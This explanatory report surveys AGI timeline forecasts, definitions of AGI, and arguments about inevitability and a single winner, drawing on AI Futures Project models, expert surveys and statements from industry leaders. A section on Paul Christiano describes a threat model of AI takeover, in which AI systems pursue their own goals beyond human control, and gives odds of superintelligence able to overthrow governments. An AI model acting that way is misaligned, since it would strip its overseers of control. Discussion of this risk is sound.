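# When AGI will arrive, whether it is inevitable, and whether one developer will reach it first

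## What is being claimed: when, whether and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that can only play chess. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. People who debate their chances often make three claims together: that AGI will arrive by some date, that nothing can prevent it, and that a single developer will get there first.

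Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They evidently think such AI is close but can be stopped, since their advice would otherwise be pointless. Someone else could believe that people will eventually build AGI whatever governments do, because knowledge is hard to suppress forever, and still expect it no earlier than the next century.

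The claim about a single winner is also separate from the others. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and a fictional company, OpenBrain, stays well ahead of its rivals. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he wrote that he expected much the same events, perhaps a year or two later, but did not expect any real company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain.

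The truth of one claim can affect how likely the others are. If AI systems can do the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), a developer a few months ahead might turn that into a much longer lead, so an early date gives some support to the idea of a single winner. An early date also leaves less time to negotiate a halt. But each of these links needs its own argument.

### What counts as AGI

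Much of the disagreement over dates is about which event to date. Of the definitions below, OpenAI's comes from the charter it adopted in 2018. The panel definition is from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, sets four conditions for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are milestones from a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. The last three entries are milestones that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses because it has almost abandoned the term AGI.

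| Definition | What a system must do | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans, with a high degree of autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Counts, though "most" leaves room to fail at it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks; cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour; be on sale | Excluded |
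| Metaculus | Pass an adversarial Turing test (judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a model car, answer exam-style questions in many fields, solve programming problems | One test |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Included |
| Full automation of labour | Be able to take over every occupation completely | Included |
| Hassabis | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not required |
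| Automated Coder | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers | Not required |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more to an AI company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Not required |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work | Not required |

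The charter's definition uses "most" where the panel's uses "every", so a single occupation in which AI still fell short, such as court interpreting, would delay AGI under the panel's definition but not under the charter's. The panel's standard also varies within its report. A footnote sets it at outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is well above the 90th percentile.

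Similar-sounding definitions can produce very different forecasts. In the survey, the researchers' median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds the gap hard to explain, since occupations are bundles of tasks. Perhaps the respondents imagined that people would still want human priests, or perhaps they did not think very hard about the question. If the second explanation is right, neither date deserves much trust, and quoting only 2047 hides the problem.

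Even the charter's one-line definition is hard to apply to an actual model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

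OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter definition into breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (no human directing each step), and says Astra advanced more in autonomy than in breadth. It also reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. There is no obvious way to convert these scores into a share of all economically valuable work, so the charter definition does not settle whether Brockman was right.

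### A system that cannot learn on the job

Suppose a company has a system that writes software and proves theorems as well as any expert but is unremarkable at everything else. It also retains nothing from one job to the next, so after a month on a project it has no more information about the client than it had on the first day.

It fails Hassabis's definition. He has listed continual learning, better memory and consistent reasoning among the things today's systems lack, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). It also fails the test in the paper *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and measures systems against a psychological model of human cognition that includes long-term memory.

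The system also fails under the charter, the panel's definition and both survey milestones, but for lack of breadth, since coding and mathematics are a small part of what people are paid to do. If it had the same skill in law, accounting and other fields but still could not learn, the results would differ. It might pass the charter's test, which requires only "most" work and so allows failure in jobs that depend entirely on experience gained in them. The panel's definition allows failure on only a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so the system would fail wherever more than a tenth depend on what workers learn on the job. HLMI requires success at every task, so the system would fail if even one depended on such learning.

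The original system does not meet all four of Metaculus's conditions because it cannot assemble the model car. None of the conditions tests learning over weeks, so if the system gained robotic skill, wide exam knowledge and good conversation, it could qualify and still have its main defect. 80,000 Hours criticises the conditions more generally as too strict, because robotics lags behind, and too lax, because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

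Automated Coder is the milestone that a brilliant but forgetful AI programmer has a good chance of meeting. The test is whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, and a company running thousands of copies of such a programmer might choose to keep the AI. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that developers could work around the forgetfulness by keeping very large files of notes for the system to read, updating its weights regularly, and training it on what all its deployed copies have done, but nobody has shown this.

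A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, the ability to choose experiments well and interpret their results, and skill at proving theorems does not guarantee it. The system is too narrow to count as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, although a forgetful system could meet the precise definition more easily than the name suggests, because engineers could do some of the learning for it. The definition requires that a large technology company with three months to prepare could use the system to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

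So two people can agree on every fact about this system and still give dates for AGI that are years apart. The size of that difference depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has greatly accelerated research, missing abilities such as continual learning will follow soon after, so all the milestones will arrive close together. Someone who doubts the acceleration has no reason to expect an Automated Coder and Hassabis's AGI in the same decade.

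### How to read a forecast

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half of the probability falls after that date, including the chance that the event never happens. A group's median is the middle answer among its members.

A forecast's range is often more informative than its median. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2032 as his median for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. A headline that gave only the 2032 date would leave out most of that forecast.

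Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave markedly different answers depending on whether they were asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year by which that chance would reach a given level.

Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP's *50* (2026) that *AI 2027* was meant to be a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030.

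Conditional forecasts hold only if something else is true, and they take a little arithmetic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date at which AGI becomes as likely as not must fall later, somewhere between 2050 and the panel's 75% mark of 2065. (The sum is rough, because the middle answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

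Other conditions concern policy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, state that their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They admit that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming one thing while their documentation implied another. Comparisons between their older and newer dates therefore need some care. To get from such a forecast to what will actually happen, a reader has to add a view about politics:

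P(AGI by T) = P(AGI by T, given no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(AGI by T, given a slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. Their overall probability of AGI by that date is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 45%. They can therefore say without contradiction that AGI by then is more likely than not if there is no slowdown, and less likely than not overall.

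Forecasts also differ in whether they concern what will be possible by a given date or what will be in use. The Metaculus question requires that someone has devised, tested and announced a system, whether or not anyone uses it. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every job, even if most people still have one. An Automated Coder might run inside a single company for months before outsiders heard of it. The panel's definition is closer to actual use, because the system has to be on sale at a tolerable price.

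The extreme case of a definition by use is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. It tied AGI to returns of about $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder, which cited The Information. Brockman now says that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first effects on the physical world, when humans no longer take part in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

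### What "inevitable" and "first" can mean

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means that AGI is physically possible, so somebody could build it given enough time. The human brain is good evidence that AGI is possible, but it is no evidence that anybody will build it.

A stronger sense is that AGI will arrive by default, unless someone deliberately stops it. Evidence for this comes from trends in capability, money and research effort. Forecasts that assume no slowdown fall under this sense. A person can accept that AGI is the default and still want to change it, as Mowshowitz does. He expects very rapid progress but notes that companies or governments may yet act together to slow or pause it, which would delay AGI.

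In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means that nobody can prevent AGI. This is a claim about every government, company and alliance, so the evidence for it has to come from politics and enforcement, such as who controls the chips and how long an agreement would hold. It is stronger than the prediction that nobody *will* prevent AGI, which could come true just because nobody tried. The claim also needs a time span, because delaying AGI for ten years is much easier than preventing it permanently. Arguments for inevitability go wrong most easily when they show that AGI is possible, or that it will arrive if nobody intervenes, and then conclude that trying to prevent it is useless.

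"First" is ambiguous in a different way. If AGI has a precise threshold and anyone reaches it, someone must be first, barring an exact tie. But a definition as fuzzy as Brockman's might not settle which of three developers got there first, and each could choose the definition under which it had won. The first to build a system also need not be the first to sell it.

A prediction of which developer will reach AGI first can be wrong even if there is a clear winner. OpenAI's charter relies on a similar prediction. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Somebody has to judge a rival's chances in advance, probably without seeing its best models.

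How long the lead lasts is a separate question. If a developer were first by six weeks, the order of arrival would have little practical effect. A lead of several years would let the developer set prices and standards, and perhaps decide who else gets access.

Even a lasting lead may not give a developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including states. A company could stay a year ahead and take most of the industry's profits while competitors with slightly weaker systems, and governments with armies and courts, were still able to resist it. Anyone who argues that the first developer will end up in charge has to explain how its advantage would grow faster than others could copy it, steal it or regulate it away.

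## The view that AGI is one to three years away

The people who expect AGI soonest, between 2027 and 2029, include heads of the companies building it, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. Some give a date for AGI itself, and others for an AI that could take over AI research, which they expect to lead to AGI soon afterwards.

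### What the developers' leaders have forecast

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as *AI 2027* notes (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since shortened his forecast, from five to ten years in December 2025, to about 2030 in May 2026, to two to three years in October 2026. Outlets disagree about the two earlier figures, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. If the figures are right, the far end of his range moved most, from about 2035 to 2029, while the near end moved from about 2030 to 2028.

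His definition includes abilities that he says AI still lacks, such as continual learning, so his October forecast is partly a prediction that researchers will work out how to add them by 2028 or 2029.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to talk about "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a great many AI systems working at once, each at the level of top human experts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei said in February 2026 that he expected this within a few years, possibly that same year, and gave a 90% chance of it within ten. He reasons that the same few ingredients have driven progress since 2017, chiefly computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He thinks AI has advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year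 or two, and faster than that in coding.

Patel pressed Amodei on tasks whose results are hard to check. A company can train AI on millions of programming attempts by checking whether each program passes its tests, but there is no comparable test for a business strategy. Amodei replied that models already apply a good deal of what they learn on checkable tasks to other tasks. Even if that stopped, he said, AI would still master everything that can be checked. Patel also asked why developers build so many training exercises if their systems will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei thought this puzzle probably would not matter, because what a model learns from the material in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

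Anthropic was more specific than its chief executive and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction more precise and gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true. It called AI that strong plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, so its disagreement with Anthropic was mainly about the date.

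Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic was also investing less than it would if it fully believed Amodei's dates. Amodei replied that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending. This makes sense, since the company must still pay for its computing capacity if the customers it bought it for arrive a year late. But it means that Anthropic's spending is weak evidence for AGI arriving in any particular year.

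OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this target need not be the date it thinks most likely. Such a system would be closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone than to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Altman, who has complained about the term AGI, had written by January 2025 that the company was aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

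These people have a commercial interest in near dates, but they also see models that nobody outside their companies can test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this access matters a great deal at present because the recent acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

### How the AI Futures Project derives its dates

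The leaders give reasons for their dates but few calculations. The AI Futures Project has published a model that anyone can run with their own numbers. The project says that data supports only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company uses ten times as much computation and also finds methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

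Earlier forecasters used the same quantity but based their target on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson later added the possibility that AI would automate part of AI research, and his model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project notes that with updated inputs, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

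The AI Futures Project bases its target on the performance of actual AI systems. In December 2025 it used time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It extended the trend to the length it thought an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo admitted that he did not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or one of a hundred years would be needed. He expected horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Assuming exponential growth instead, with his other settings unchanged, moved his date five years later.

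Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the target in August 2026. One uses AI companies' revenue. The one they like best uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder is then

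t = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

where D is the doubling time of the excess, U_now is the uplift today and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 and 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The figure of 2 for current uplift is a compromise. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees estimated uplift at about 4 on average. With an uplift of 1.2, the formula would give May 2029. Keeping Kokotajlo's 2 but doubling D to ten months would give early 2030.

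D is hard to estimate because the evidence comes mostly from the same employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half with a correction for one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. If the employees always exaggerate to the same degree, their answers will still show roughly the right growth rate, but their exaggeration can grow with their enthusiasm. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

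All three ways of setting the target gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only modest support for the dates, because the methods differ in the level of effective compute at which they place the Automated Coder but share the rest of the model.

### From coding to research judgment

An Automated Coder lets a company run experiments faster, but someone with research taste still has to decide which experiments are worth running. In the model, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's research taste matches the best human researcher's.

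How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly that taste improves afterward, and how much it helps to code faster. Further improvements in coding help less and less, because even a company with unlimited free programmers has a fixed number of chips on which to run experiments. Better taste partly overcomes this limit by getting more out of each experiment.

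What happens next depends on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the one before. Let *b* be the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took, and suppose the first takes six months. With *b* = 0.7, the value in the older model behind *AI 2027*, five doublings take less than 17 months, and if there were no other limits, any number of them would fit into 20 months. With *b* = 1.2, the first five take almost four years. The value of *b* depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

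In December 2025, Lifland's median for *b* was 1.2 when improvements in taste were the only source of progress, but 38% of his simulations had *b* below 1, and 17% were at least as fast as the older model. In practice, growth in computing power also speeds up progress. After adjusting for factors the model leaves out, such as AI's effect on chip manufacturing, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. The August version accounts for the time needed to train a new model before better software brings any benefit, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely.

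The date of the Automated Coder and the speed of progress after it are separate forecasts, and Kokotajlo trusted the second less. He did not trust the first much either, but he trusted no other single method more than the one behind it.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* stayed centred on 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that the most likely single year, although its authors' median forecasts were already later when it came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog and co-wrote the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In *My AI Opinions*, on the same blog, he gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives even odds that ten years or more would then pass before AI actually did half of those jobs.

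The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 and have moved earlier three times since. The April 2026 figures below are from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The ranges in brackets run from a 10% to a 90% chance.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
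| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved further than the table shows, because the November row is for a later, harder milestone. In August, Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2030. Three months later, he thought an AI that could replace the researchers as well as the coders would probably exist by the end of 2027. He and his co-authors also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028, a range that covers their differing estimates.

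The move to later dates in December had little to do with events. With median settings, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder five years later than the old model did. The AI Futures Project attributes two of those years to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model had in effect ignored that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and it contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the chips needed for experiments. Changes to other settings made up the rest. An error nobody has found yet might move the date by as much as these corrections did.

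After the December revision, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new date for superintelligence was 2034, while Kokotajlo himself was saying "around 2030". Some press items still gave 2034 as his forecast in October 2026, after the group had twice moved its dates earlier.

### The November revision

The biggest reason for the latest change was METR's report from inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress happen about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The forecasters therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the model.

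| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much uplift each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
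| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Davidson's result assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, which is a major point of dispute. Several of the other methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. The forecasters also warn that the staff reports used in the second method may be too optimistic.

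The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on data about one company, Anthropic, and two of them use what its staff say about their productivity. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The case for 2027 would be much weaker if the true rate were near the bottom of that range.

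The February 2027 result comes from only a few simulations, because the forecasters threw away every one that did not match METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the model is sound and events have taken an unlikely path, but if the estimate was so improbable because the model is wrong, there is no particular reason to trust the simulations that fit it. The forecasters think the model went wrong somewhere but could not reach firm conclusions about where. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later, because growth between the two dates was then slower than in most of the simulations that matched METR's estimate. They published in a hurry because they thought the matter urgent, and they said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion.

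### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Christiano reaches a similar view without a model of this kind. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into usable chatbots, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures reprinted in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He was not speaking for the Foundation.

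He uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. This is different from AGI, because the AI would have to be very capable, turn against human control and then win. The probability he gives to very capable AI arriving in a given period must therefore be at least as high as the probability he gives to a takeover in that period.

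He gave that estimate more directly on Patel's podcast, where he saw a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Patel put it as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). One in three is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, but it is for a more capable system. It also means that even Christiano thinks such a system probably won't exist by late 2027.

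His main argument is an analogy with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his Toronto audience that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than there had been in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. The two fields are similar in many respects, and AI companies have put far more money and attention into automating their own research than into automating mathematics.

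Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. This difference is serious because a mathematician can check a proof without running anything, while a researcher often has to test a new training method on many expensive chips. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can come up with ideas, but weaker evidence of how fast a company can test them.

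Christiano said that progress must slow eventually, but he saw no evidence that it would do so in the next four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. If the next four years bring as much change as the period since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He does not claim to have calculated any of this. He says that no quantitative model or comparable past event can settle the risk of a takeover, and that any number for it is a subjective opinion.

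Patel moved to earlier dates in November as well, though for years he had been among those most insistent that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. He had pressed Amodei on that point in February, and it came up again in his interview with Christiano. They also discussed why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, an awkward question for anyone expecting AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had also treated revenue as evidence, saying in December 2025 that growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be a reason for earlier dates and growth of twofold or less a reason for later ones.

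Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also expects fast progress, but somewhat slower than others who hold this view. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. That suggests his median is some time in 2028, a year or so after the AI Futures Project's.

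His reasons are mostly about how much weight to give new evidence. Measurements of past progress are noisy, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted date a long way, as the uplift formula shows. He also thinks that many of the people who changed their minds in November were catching up with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months, and that some then went too far. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with things looking mostly normal.

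He expects critics to declare everyone discredited if 2027 passes quietly, and he objects that half of all events should happen after a good forecaster's median date. That defence works well for him and for Christiano, who both put the odds for 2027 below 50%. It helps the AI Futures Project less, because it called a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely. A quiet 2027 should count against that forecast, though it would not refute it.

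### What the near dates take for granted

These forecasts allow little time for a deliberate slowdown, though several of the people predicting the earliest dates are trying to bring one about. The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Mowshowitz all state this assumption, and all three want someone to slow development. Amodei has also published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, with proposals for legislation, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

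They also assume that progress will not stall by itself in the next few years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Companies had gained a lot by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and he expected that they could not keep expanding it so fast. METR estimates that progress sped up instead. This is probably the best evidence for the near dates, since it went against what one of their leading advocates had expected. But the growth in computing power may not continue for long. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage to start limiting that growth around 2028. If he is right, a forecast of 2027 or 2028 that proves too early could be wrong by much more than a year.

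Forecasters who hold this view also assume that AI's known weaknesses will turn out to be unimportant or will soon be fixed. Hassabis's forecast depends on continual learning arriving in time, while Amodei and Kokotajlo think developers may be able to do without human-like continual learning. Kokotajlo is confident partly because AI overcame one supposedly fundamental limitation after another in the past ten years. But he made an exception for continual learning and learning from little data, where he thought AI might have covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

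Forecasts that start from automated research also depend on skill at AI research leading quickly to skill at everything else. The AI Futures Project describes this part of its model as "very rough". Software companies can measure how much faster their engineers work, but nobody has comparable figures for how soon an excellent AI researcher would produce an excellent lawyer or court interpreter. If that step is slow, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 as predicted while AGI, in the sense used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is still years away.

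## Surveys and forecasting panels that put AGI in the 2030s to 2050s

Most larger groups of forecasters expect AGI later than the heads of the AI companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it around the middle of the century. AI Impacts ran the researcher survey that gave the dates 2047 and 2116. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it repeated the survey in December 2024 and got earlier dates, but published them only in September 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI sooner. Samotsvety (2023), a team of unusually successful forecasters, fell in between.

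| Forecast | When people answered | Who answered | Event | As likely as not by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | A team of forecasters | AI passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 2041 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
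| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Metaculus | Up to February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 responses | Its four conditions | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

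### The panel's date is later than it looks

The institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. In 2025, 277 experts answered LEAP's *Wave 2*: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. More than half were economists or think-tank staff.

The institute asked its AGI question in spring 2026. The experts and the superforecasters, who have a proven record in scored tournaments, both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree this century, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the agreement will come by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

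Multiplying each of the experts' chances by that 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early to quote as the year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not.

Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate answer. Suppose three experts give chances of 90%, 80% and 50% that AGI will arrive before 2100, and chances of 50%, 20% and 60% that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives chances of 45%, 16% and 30% for AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 30%.

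The multiplication would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, so that those surer of AGI this century also expected it sooner. People probably do answer roughly like that, in which case 2057 is not far off. The institute could check by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

The question is also about what panellists will agree on. If a system met the definition in 2045, it might take a few more years for most of them to agree that it had.

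The institute has itself misinterpreted the answers to a question of this kind. In 2025 it asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert said 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that a predicted share of panellists is not a probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would still be 23%, even though every expert would be sure that most of the panel would choose something slower. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does not have this problem because it asks for a probability directly.

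The median also shows little about how unsure the panel is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions analysed, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if we knew which experts were right, much of the uncertainty would remain, because those experts were unsure themselves.

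### What published researchers expect

AI Impacts has asked researchers almost the same questions since 2016, so its surveys show how opinion has moved. The forecast date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Forecasts of dates in the 2040s predate the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, from a poll first published in 2014. Their result shows that the choice of respondents and questionnaire can affect forecasts as much as years of progress in AI. Because they polled different people, it is not evidence that opinion moved later and then came back.

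Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues ran the 2023 survey and first reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without disruption, such as a world war that stops research. The panel's 80% estimate has no such condition, so panellists had to allow for wars and bans.

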